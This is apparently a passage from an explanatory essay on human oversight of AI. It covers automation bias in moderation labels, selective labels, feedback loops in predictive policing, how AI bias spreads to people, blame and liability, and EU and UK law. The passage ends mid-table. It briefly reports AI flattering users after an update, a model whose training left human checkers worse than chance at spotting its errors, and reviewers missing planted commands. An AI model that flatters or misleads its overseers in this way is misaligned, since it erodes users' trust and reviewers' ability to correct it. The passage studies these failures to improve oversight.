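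If reviewers see the model's suggestion before they decide, some of their labels will merely repeat it. Suppose the moderation platform shows its reviewers a suggested verdict on each of the month's 2,000 uncertain posts, and 200 of the suggestions are wrong. The reviewers correct 40 of these and accept the other 160, perhaps because of automation bias. They never override a correct suggestion. The engineers then store all 2,000 verdicts as human labels.

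| Comparison | Matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestions with the truth | 1,800 | 90% |
| Reviewers' labels with the truth | 1,840 | 92% |
| Model's suggestions with reviewers' labels | 1,960 | 98% |

The model is wrong on 10 per cent of these posts, but the company could truthfully announce that it agrees with human reviewers 98 per cent of the time. A reader would probably infer that it is wrong on only 2 per cent.

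The labels are also a bad test for the next version. A version that reproduced all of them would score 100 per cent despite getting 160 verdicts wrong, while one that judged every post correctly would score 92 per cent. A manager who chose the version that agreed more often with reviewers would pick the worse one.

Retraining can reduce the number of errors. If reviewers caught a fifth of them every month and the model learned perfectly from each correction, the number would fall from 200 to 160, then to 128, and to about 100 after a third round of retraining. But the remaining errors are likely to be the kinds that reviewers tend to miss, such as a threat in unfamiliar slang. Reviewers may catch almost none of these, and each round of training will teach the model that its mistakes were right.

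The platform can expose the problem by having careful reviewers blind-label a random 200 of the 2,000 posts. They should find about 20 on which the model was wrong. Chance could easily make it 12 or 28, but even 12 is three times the number expected at a 2 per cent error rate. The original reviewers will have accepted about 16 of the 20 mistakes, which also gives the platform a rough estimate of how often its reviewers catch errors.

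### Outcomes that nobody sees

A careful reader can judge a post again, but some decisions can be judged only by what happens later, and the decision itself may prevent anyone from seeing that outcome. This is the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering it as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans.

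Human loan officers decided the applications, and the company recorded whether approved borrowers repaid. When a model would have refused an applicant the officers had approved, D'Amour could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. He couldn't do this for applicants the model would have approved but the officers had refused, because they had no loan to repay.

Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have approved 100 of the 400 they refused. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have defaulted. The company could guess from approved borrowers who look similar on paper, but officers may have acted on something missing from the files, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

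A randomised trial like the one in Wisconsin can measure whether the model's advice improves officers' decisions, but not exactly how well the model would do alone. D'Amour explains that such a trial can still narrow the range of possible answers more than data from one group alone could, because officers with and without the advice may approve different applicants and so reveal different outcomes.

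The same gap appears in many fields. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for the calls that a person screened in. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases from medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation. The gap also appears when a driver takes over from a car, because nobody will know whether the car would have braked in time.

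On the moderation platform, the gap could push the model towards removing posts. If a reviewer wrongly keeps a post, users may complain and reveal the mistake. If she wrongly removes one, only its author is likely to object, and the author may not bother to appeal. The engineers would then collect many corrections that favour removal and few that favour keeping posts, even if reviewers made both mistakes equally often.

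Treating past decisions as outcomes would only hide the gap. If the lender recorded every refused applicant as a defaulter, the next model would learn the officers' suspicions as if they were facts about repayment.

### Decisions that choose the next data

The problem can get worse over time if each version of a model determines where people look for the data that will train the next one. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to direct police patrols. Officers find crimes in the places they patrol, and those crimes go into the records that determine where they patrol next.

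Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with balls in an urn. In the simplest version, two areas share one police officer:

1. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to the area that matches its colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

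Suppose a visit to area A has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a crime, and a visit to area B has an 11 per cent chance. A sensible system would send police to B slightly more than half the time, but Ensign and colleagues prove that a system that learns from the crimes its own visits uncover will eventually send them almost always to B. At first, police find about 11 crimes in B for every 10 in A. The extra crimes found in B bring more visits there, which uncover more crimes, and A's share of the visits shrinks towards zero.

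If the two areas have identical crime rates, the system doesn't learn that either. The long-run split of visits depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. Old records can therefore influence patrols indefinitely.

An earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac had found this pattern using PredPol, a commercial system, and drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, although estimates based on public health data showed that drug use was distributed differently. Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The neighbourhood with the most records had 609 incidents, against 7 in one they picked at random, but its estimated rate of drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. Visits in proportion to drug use would have sent 61 per cent of police to the first neighbourhood,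 but the urn model sent all of them there.

Crime reports from residents can help, because they also come from areas where no police are present. In theory, though, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first neighbourhood would still get about 66 per cent of the visits.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that police visit more often. If police go to one of two areas 90 per cent of the time, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in the other. It could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily visited areas. In simulations of PredPol over a year, the correction brought predictions close to the correct split on average, though they still varied a good deal. Because the correction changes the software's input data, a police force could apply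 it without access to the vendor's code.

All of these results come from models and simulations, under the generous assumption that officers detect crime, and residents report it, at its true rate. If officers record more of what they see in one area than in another, the correction may fail. It also can't restore information about a place that nobody visits.

The platform would risk the same loop if it assigned reviewers to topics based on the violations they had found the month before. Cursor's Tab has a related gap, because programmers can't accept a suggestion the model never showed. Its training method partly makes up for this by adding some randomness to the model's behaviour, so that suggestions it is slightly less likely to make still appear sometimes and get a response.

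### When the model changes its reviewers

Human judgement may not stay independent of a model that people use every day. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The experiment had three stages:

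1. Fifty people each judged 100 sets, and called 53 per cent of them more sad.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. It called 65 per cent of new sets more sad.
3. Fifty new people first did the task alone. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the model's answer and could change their own.

Working alone, the people in the third stage called 49.9 per cent of sets more sad. When they worked with the model, this rose to 56.3 per cent overall and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. These percentages count only their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were applying it themselves.

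The model exaggerated the original bias because it learned from inconsistent answers. The first group was right only 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the model on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced a 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set more sad. A moderation model could likewise exaggerate a slight prejudice that reviewers share, especially on posts where their verdicts are otherwise close to guesswork.

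Bias did not grow when people took the model's place. Participants who had studied the first group's answers called 55 per cent of new sets more sad, and people who then saw their answers showed no significant change. People changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11 per cent of disagreements with another person. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants still became biased, but less so.

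The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that drew 85 per cent of financial managers as White men. After looking at these pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

Accurate models had the opposite effect. In a task where people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates towards its bias by a similar amount relative to their baseline, yet participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Asking reviewers whether a model has affected their judgement is therefore a poor check.

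Glickman and Sharot showed bias growing as it passed from people to a model and on to other people. They did not train a second model on the third group's answers, so their study doesn't show what happens after several rounds. They also didn't test how long the effect lasts, and a moderator has longer to read a post than the half second their participants had. Even so, a moderator who has seen the model's suggestions for months may bring its bias to a post she labels blind, so at least some blind labellers should be people who have not worked with the model.

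### Safeguards, in order

The platform should begin by recording what each reviewer saw, because it can't reconstruct this later. The log should include the model's version, its suggestion and score, any highlighted passages, and whether the reviewer saw these before or after giving her verdict.

With those records, engineers can mark the origin of every label. They should use different marks for verdicts that a reviewer gave blind, verdicts that she gave after seeing a suggestion, and labels that software inferred from someone's behaviour. Inferred labels need care because they can be wrong. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the programmer makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if she was answering the phone. Engineers who can identify inferred labels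 can give them less weight or leave them out.

The platform should draw the random sample for blind labelling from all 100,000 posts, including the 98,000 that the model decides alone. Mistakes among those 98,000 may be rare. If the model is wrong on 490 of them, a random sample of 200 of those posts would contain one mistake on average, and a sample of 2,000 would contain ten. The platform can sample some kinds of post more heavily, as long as it records each post's chance of selection and weights the results to match.

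When the correct answer depends on later events, a blind label is only a second opinion. A lender could learn more by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting some losses. A child-protection agency could not ethically ignore randomly chosen calls, but it might look into a few that it would otherwise screen out.

The engineers must then keep some of the blind labels out of training, for the same reason as the pharmacists' test questions. They could train on half of these labels and test on the rest, adding new posts to both halves each month.

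Finally, the platform should tell reviewers that their decisions train the model. A moderator may remove a borderline post on a Friday evening because leaving it up all weekend seems risky. If she knows that her decision will also be a training label, and the form allows it, she can mark the removal as a precaution so that engineers can leave it out of the training data. However, a reviewer who knows this and dislikes a rule could repeatedly vote against it to try to change the model. The engineers could detect this by comparing that reviewer's decisions with other people's blind labels on the same posts.

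## Who is accountable for the outcome

A moderation platform removes a post in which a woman quotes a threat that somebody sent her. When she complains, the company looks first at the reviewer, because the log shows that the reviewer clicked "remove" at 14:05. But the reviewer was applying a rule that made no exception for quotations. The reviewer also saw a suggested verdict of "remove" from a model trained on labels from contractors who had worked under the same rule.

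### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who was responsible for the removal may have any of four things in mind:

- **Causal contribution:** the outcome would have been different, or less likely, if the person had acted differently.
- **Moral responsibility:** the person deserves blame or credit. Philosophers usually require that she contributed to the outcome and knew enough about what she was doing.
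- **Legal liability:** a court or regulator can make a person or company pay for the harm, or punish them.
- **Duty to explain:** somebody is entitled to an account of the decision, and a person or company has to give it.

Causal responsibility, blame, legal liability and the duty to explain a decision often fall on different parties. Suppose a reviewer removed a post. She contributed causally, because she could have clicked "keep", but she deserves little blame if her employer gave her a strict code and 20 seconds per post. The company may be liable, and it owes the post's author an explanation, even though no manager saw the post.

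A company's records determine how visible a person is, but not how much influence she has, which depends on how many outputs would change if she judged differently. If 300 posts a month quote threats and 20 reviewers decide 15 each, the person who wrote the rule for them influences twenty times as many of these posts as any one reviewer. Yet the company identifies only the reviewer in the log entry for each removal.

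### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator protects the technology, because people go on believing that it works.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. A pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

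American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. Certification rules also made pilot error the easiest fault to find. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how well the software and pilot manage the handover together.

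The operator of an Uber test car was in a similar position in March 2018, when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car drove by default, and she could veto its driving by braking or steering. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for her to do. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber's software also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

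The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone, for the last six seconds before the crash. Prosecutors charged only her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with the victim's family, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any form.

The operator was not blameless, and Elish doesn't claim that operators in moral crumple zones make no mistakes. But the blame she received was out of proportion to her control. Uber chose to rely on one person staying alert through long stretches of inactivity and could have changed that arrangement for every test car, while she could only have been more careful in her own.

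Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician saw a message suggesting that the machine had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician had no way of knowing anything was wrong. Elish also notes that the public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

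An operator is most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and she had some sign of trouble. A moderator meets both conditions if she removes a post that is in the news by evening. Her employer can dismiss her the next morning, but correcting the model takes weeks. Elish studied press coverage and official reports of a few famous accidents, so her work shows how operators come to be blamed but not how often. She deliberately leaves out legal liability.

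### What overseers feel responsible for

Operators also judge their own responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limiting people's choices changes how responsible they feel. Its 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions.

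People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, but the number of options made no significant difference among those three groups. Chiodo and colleagues' classification has a boundary in the same place, between trivial monitoring and a real final choice.

The participants answered the questions just after the tenth flight, in which every action led to a crash. Those with several options felt responsible even though none of their choices could have prevented the accident, so having a choice on the screen was apparently enough to make them feel that way. A company could exploit this by giving reviewers a second button that changes nothing important, so that they feel responsible and complain less about the system. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

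Participants without a choice held themselves less responsible, but the developer's share of responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the responsibility seems to have been assigned to nobody. The results for the AI system are less clear, because Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that its share did not change but report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

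The experiment also offers little support for a compromise between safety and responsibility. In the first nine flights, the AI system always left the correct action available, but participants with two options chose no more accurately than those with six. Accuracy improved only when the system left a single option. The participants were mostly inexperienced and knew that no real drone would crash, and the study measured feelings rather than who deserved blame. Still, an organisation that appoints an overseer so that someone feels answerable should check that this person also has control.

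### Machines that surprise their makers

Blame for a single decision tends to fall on a person who had too little control over it, while the worry about training is that nobody had enough control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the maker to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. Similarly, someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

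A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then injures a child. The makers could not have predicted either event, and the owners were even less able to. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so its maker cannot prevent them all without stopping the learning. Matthias concludes that our usual ways of assigning responsibility leave a gap.

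He concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be accountable for selling it without proper warnings. This concession is important because a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Someone who lets an aggressive dog run loose can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Similarly, the lift's maker could have programmed it to answer every call within five minutes, whatever it learned, and to alert a technician if it failed, without predicting conferences on the 34th floor.

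Developers therefore remain answerable for deciding whether to put a model into service, how closely to watch it, and when to change or withdraw it, even when it behaves unexpectedly. Matthias rejects having a human expert check every output, because people want such machines precisely where experts are scarce. But monitoring doesn't require an expert for every case, since careful reviewers can check a random sample, as the moderation platform does.

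The gap is also smaller for models that stay fixed between releases, because somebody can test each new version, delay it or keep the old one. OpenAI did not foresee how much its April 2025 update would flatter users, but its managers decided to launch it despite testers' doubts, and they can be asked why. A company that releases a new version every few hours has less time for tests, but it chose that pace.

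Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and separating them reduces the gap further. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, warns users, monitors it and fixes faults quickly, but the model still causes harm that nobody could reasonably have expected. Perhaps no one deserves blame. A law can still require compensation from the developer, which earns money from the product and can insure against such losses.

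### Many people, each with a small part

Many people contribute to training, which makes responsibility for the outcome hard to assign even when the outcome is no surprise. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and one of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. The technician who operated it was not the only one to blame, but so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to see.

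In a hypothetical case, 40 contractors each label 25 quoted threats as violations, and the platform's model learns to remove such posts. Leaving out any one contractor's labels would not change the model's behavior, but together the 40 changed what happens to every user who quotes a threat. It would be a mistake to give each of them a fortieth of the blame, because they all followed an instruction that the policy team wrote and the developer sent out. Whoever could have changed all 1,000 labels by changing one sentence of that instruction is the most accountable.

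Sometimes a company doesn't know whether a person or an AI graded its model's answers. OpenAI pays contractors to grade its models' answers to real users. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that several of these contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A contractor who did this can tell a developer little about why an answer got its grade.

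Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos cases for a way to divide liability. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had caused it, so the courts imposed liability on every employer that had materially increased the risk. In some cases, an employer that accounted for 30 per cent of the exposure paid 30 per cent of the damages. A later statute let a victim recover full damages from one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

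They propose this approach for systems in which a person and a program exchange many questions, but it suits training at least as well. Overworked labellers, a bad rule and a skipped test can each raise the risk of a wrongful removal, even if nobody can say which one caused a particular removal. Dividing the damages would be harder than in the asbestos cases, where courts could measure exposure in years of employment, because there is no similar unit for a badly worded instruction. The later statute is the better model, because the injured person can claim from one company and leave it to settle with its suppliers.

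### Whether explanation and attribution conflict

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it. Repeated exchange between a person and a program makes the program easier to follow but the person's contribution harder to isolate, while a single approval has the opposite effect. They argue for this claim but do not test it.

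Replaying a decision with different answers is a partial test of how a person influenced it. Suppose a lending program asks a bank officer the same five yes-or-no questions about every applicant and turns one applicant down. The bank can run the program with all 32 combinations of answers to see which would have led to a loan. Here, asking more questions makes the decision easier to explain without hiding the officer's part in it.

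Chiodo and colleagues focus mainly on programs whose next question depends on the last answer. The bank can still change the final answer and see the result. But if it changes the first, the program may ask questions the officer never answered, and somebody has to guess her answers. Attribution does become less certain as the exchange gets longer, so the claim is right about the general direction.

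The other half of the claim is weaker, because a short process may only make it clear who acted last. In 2019, the fire alarm at Notre-Dame Cathedral sent an employee the message "fire" without giving the fire's exact location. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the employee was on his third day and working alone. The guard he called climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. The guard who took the wrong stairs is easy to identify, but it is much harder to determine how much of the delay was due to him, to the people who designed the message, or to those who left a new employee without support.

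Chiodo and colleagues warn against making scapegoats of operators, but the clear attribution they see in short processes makes scapegoating easy. A complete log also helps with both tasks. The trade-off is better understood as a drawback of long exchanges, which good records can reduce, than as a rule for every system.

### How the law treats single decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

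In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

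The bank formally had to approve every loan, but the court looked at how it used the score in practice. According to the German court that referred the dispute, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also saw that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank could not explain how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, and SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing.

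Chiodo and colleagues write that SCHUFA violated the GDPR. Baum and Laux write more cautiously that, under the ruling, producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. Their version is the accurate one, because the court left it to the German judges to decide whether an exception applied.

Frequent agreement between a bank's decisions and a score is also imperfect evidence that the score influenced them, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed. To show that its staff make their own decisions, a bank could have them decide a random sample of applications without the score.

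The United Kingdom replaced Article 22 in its own law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, effective February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People affected must still be able to get information, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

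According to Chiodo and colleagues, guidance from the UK's data protection authority requires the human to weigh up and interpret the output before applying it. Clearly, a clerk who signs without reading fails this requirement. It is harder to judge a clerk who reads every file but almost never notices an error. The share of deliberately planted errors she catches would be better evidence of whether she meets the requirement than her job description.

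Removing a post may not have a significant enough effect to fall under these rules. Losing one holiday photograph probably does not, but losing an account that someone earns a living from might. The EU's Digital Services Act helps the person who posted the quoted threat more directly. The platform must give her reasons for the removal and tell her about any use of automation. Unless the company is small, it must also let her complain, and it cannot decide the complaint by automation alone.

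### How the law treats training and change

The EU's AI Act regulates both how developers build and change a high-risk system and what role people play while it is in use. Under Article 14, which covers use, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand an output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring that no decision be made without a person, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who can correct the system. A clerk who must approve every loan, but cannot stop the system or see how it reached its result, might satisfy that reading of Article 22 but not Article 14.

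The two laws also give companies different incentives, because meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, while adding a person doesn't lighten the duties under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

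Three other provisions deal with training and change:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Its bearing on a training cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Manage training data properly, including its origin, labelling and underlying assumptions, and examine it for bias | Covers labellers' work and the instructions behind it, with special attention to outputs that influence later inputs |
| Article 15(4) | Reduce the risk that biased outputs of a system that keeps learning will feed back into it | Covers the loop in which reviewers accept a model's mistakes and the model learns from their verdicts |
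| Article 43(4) | Have a system assessed again after a substantial modification | Exempts changes to a learning system that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment |

Article 43(4) is a practical answer to Matthias. The provider has to state in advance which changes it expects, though it doesn't have to predict everything the system will learn. If the system changes substantially in some other way, the provider needs a new assessment before it can treat the result as the approved product. A provider might weaken this rule by describing the expected changes so broadly that almost anything fits. It is also unclear whether a model that engineers retrain every month from stored labels "continues to learn" in the sense of the Act. If it does not, each new version could still be a substantial modification.

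In December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices.

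Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company with an old hiring model therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged, even if retraining would improve it. Content moderation is not among the listed uses, so the platform would not have to follow Articles 10 and 15(4), though it could do so as good practice.

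These duties mainly concern companies and regulators. For someone who has suffered harm, the new Product Liability Directive matters more. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning affects it.

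Under the directive, manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within their control. According to the introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The maker of a learning system may still have the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries can choose to exclude it.

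In Matthias's examples, the injured child would have a claim if the court found the galloping robot defective. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the executive would get nothing under it. A wrongly removed post normally involves none of the covered harms, so the person who wrote it has to rely on the Digital Services Act and her contract with the platform.

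### When a rule protects the system

Laws that require a human overseer may make matters worse. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and can blame that official when the algorithm fails.

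The evidence on reviewers, such as Anthropic's test with planted commands, strongly supports the first objection. The second is harder to test because it is a claim about how institutions behave, though the crumple zone and the incentive in Article 22 are both forms of it. Before the public can review the plan, Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, who have more control over it than the official at the screen.

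There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a human decision-maker. A woman who loses custody of a child or is refused asylum may reasonably want a person to hear her and take responsibility for the answer. She may also need someone who can recognise a circumstance the form didn't cover. Proof that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average would not resolve her concern, which is about how the state should treat her.

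That argument supports some human roles much better than others. An official who meets her, gives reasons and can reverse the decision shows her respect and lets her contest it. A reviewer she never meets, who approves 300 files an hour, does neither. If she later learns that the "human decision" was one click, she may well feel more insulted than if the agency had told her that a machine decided.

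### The wrongly removed post

The company should answer to the woman who quoted a threat. She should not have to find out which supplier labelled the training data. Inside the company, the person in each role should explain and repair the part they control.

| Role | Must be able to explain | Must be able to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | What she saw, including the suggested verdict, and which rule she applied | Correct her verdict, or send a doubtful case to someone with more discretion |
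| Labelling contractor | Who labelled similar posts, under which instructions, and whether they used AI | Have people relabel those posts, and report rules that labellers find unclear |
| Policy team | Why the rule covers quoted threats and which cases the team considered | Add an exception, and tell reviewers, labellers and the developer when it takes effect |
| Developer | How the labels and score limits led to the suggestion, and how often the model errs on quotations | Correct the data, retrain the model and search for other posts that it wrongly removed |
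| Release manager | Which tests she saw, which faults she knew about and why she approved the version | Restore an earlier version, or send every quoted threat to reviewers until a new one is ready |

Each explanation depends on records the company must keep from the start, such as which version of the instructions was behind each label. The last column also helps check whether the arrangement is fair. If the reviewer has no way to flag a doubtful case, the company cannot fairly blame her for not flagging it, and whoever designed her screen is accountable for that.

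The repairs also take different amounts of time. Appeals staff can restore the post the same day. The policy team may need a week to write an exception that people can't abuse by putting their own threats in quotation marks, and the developer may need a month to retrain and test the model. Until then, the release manager should send quoted threats to reviewers who know about the coming exception, or the platform will keep removing posts by other people who report threats.

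## How to choose where human effort gives control

A contractor who labels posts for the moderation platform has influence, because the system's outputs would differ if she judged differently. Her labels may help change what happens to hundreds of posts a month, but she can't save a particular post from removal. A reviewer can save the post in front of her, even if she changes the outcome for only a few dozen a month. She therefore also has control, which is the ability to bring about an intended change in time for it to matter.

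People can also have control without influence. An operator who can stop a machine at any moment, but has never needed to, has changed none of its outputs. Removing the stop button would still be a mistake, because she could no longer use it if something went wrong.

### Whether training can provide control

Wilson and colleagues accept that training on human feedback is a real loop, but write that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". They distinguish two senses of "loop". Someone whose colleagues keep her "in the loop" receives information but normally doesn't have to act on it. A control loop also carries back instructions that change what the system does.

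Baum and Laux count retraining as delayed correction when a person orders it after reviewing a system's behaviour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly treats retraining as part of "systemic oversight", and gives the example of a designer who retrains a model after noticing its performance drift over many tasks.

Wilson and colleagues write about people whose feedback helps a model improve, while Baum and Laux describe a reviewer who has decided that the model needs to change. A company can use a process built to raise accuracy to fix a dangerous fault, so the loop's original purpose doesn't settle whether retraining gives control. Retraining gives control if somebody sees how the model behaves in use, has the authority to change it, and verifies that the change happened.

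Suppose the platform's software retrains the model every month on the reviewers' verdicts and releases the new version automatically. Nobody controls how the new version behaves, even though it is trained on thousands of human judgements. Now suppose a safety manager notices from appeals that the model removes posts that quote threats. She orders 1,000 new labels on such posts and holds back the next version until it handles quotations correctly. The labelling work and the software are the same as before, but she now controls how the model treats quotations.

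Verification is the easiest of the three conditions to skip. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI systems that act through robots and other machines, requires tests on scenes, objects and operators that engineers kept out of training. Engineers haven't shown that a feedback loop works if the system improves only on the kind of data they collected, or if its average success rate rises but it becomes less safe. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, balanced training sometimes failed to shift a model's political leaning, so a developer who didn't check could wrongly believe she had corrected it.

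Even the safety manager controls only later outputs. A month's delay may be acceptable for removed posts that quote threats, if appeals staff restore them in the meantime. But a later correction does not help a woman whose violent former husband has just read her home address on the platform.

### Six facts that decide the choice

Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest method, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Reviewing overall results works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The usual advice is to combine methods according to the stakes. To do that, an assessor needs to know, for each kind of output, how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much time there is to act, how many outputs there are, how often the same error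 repeats, and whether people can recognise it.

Severity and reversibility come first because they determine whether the organisation can let a mistake happen and learn from it. If the platform wrongly removes a holiday photograph, it can restore the photograph the next day. But if a post reveals someone's address, a person or a rule has to act before the post appears, because removing it later won't make readers forget the address.

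The time available determines whether a veto is real. A person can prevent harm by stepping in only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

A person who needs 35 seconds in total to intervene can stop a payment that the bank holds for an hour, but not a file deletion that takes one second, however closely she watches.

Sending a reviewer fewer actions can help her catch more of the dangerous ones, because her attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that sends her five actions a day with one that sends her 500. She reads all five carefully, but when she gets 500, she is approving by reflex by the 300th. Suppose ten dangerous actions occur in a month. The narrow filter sends her six of them and she catches 90 per cent, or about five. The broad filter sends her all ten, but she catches only 30 per cent, or three. These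 results come from modelling rather than tests on people, though the falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is consistent with them.

The more often a mistake is likely to recur, the stronger the case for adding labels, because correcting a model's tendency affects every later case of the same kind. Labels are a poor way to deal with a mistake that may never recur.

Finally, every form of human review depends on whether people can recognise errors. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did worse than chance after the model's feedback training. More reviewers like them would add delay but no protection, and a model trained on their labels would learn their mistakes. When reviewers cannot recognise errors, the organisation needs to give them better tools or set a limit that works even if nobody spots the error, such as a maximum payment. If it can do neither,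 it should not use the system for that task.

| Position | Facts that favour it | Main weakness |
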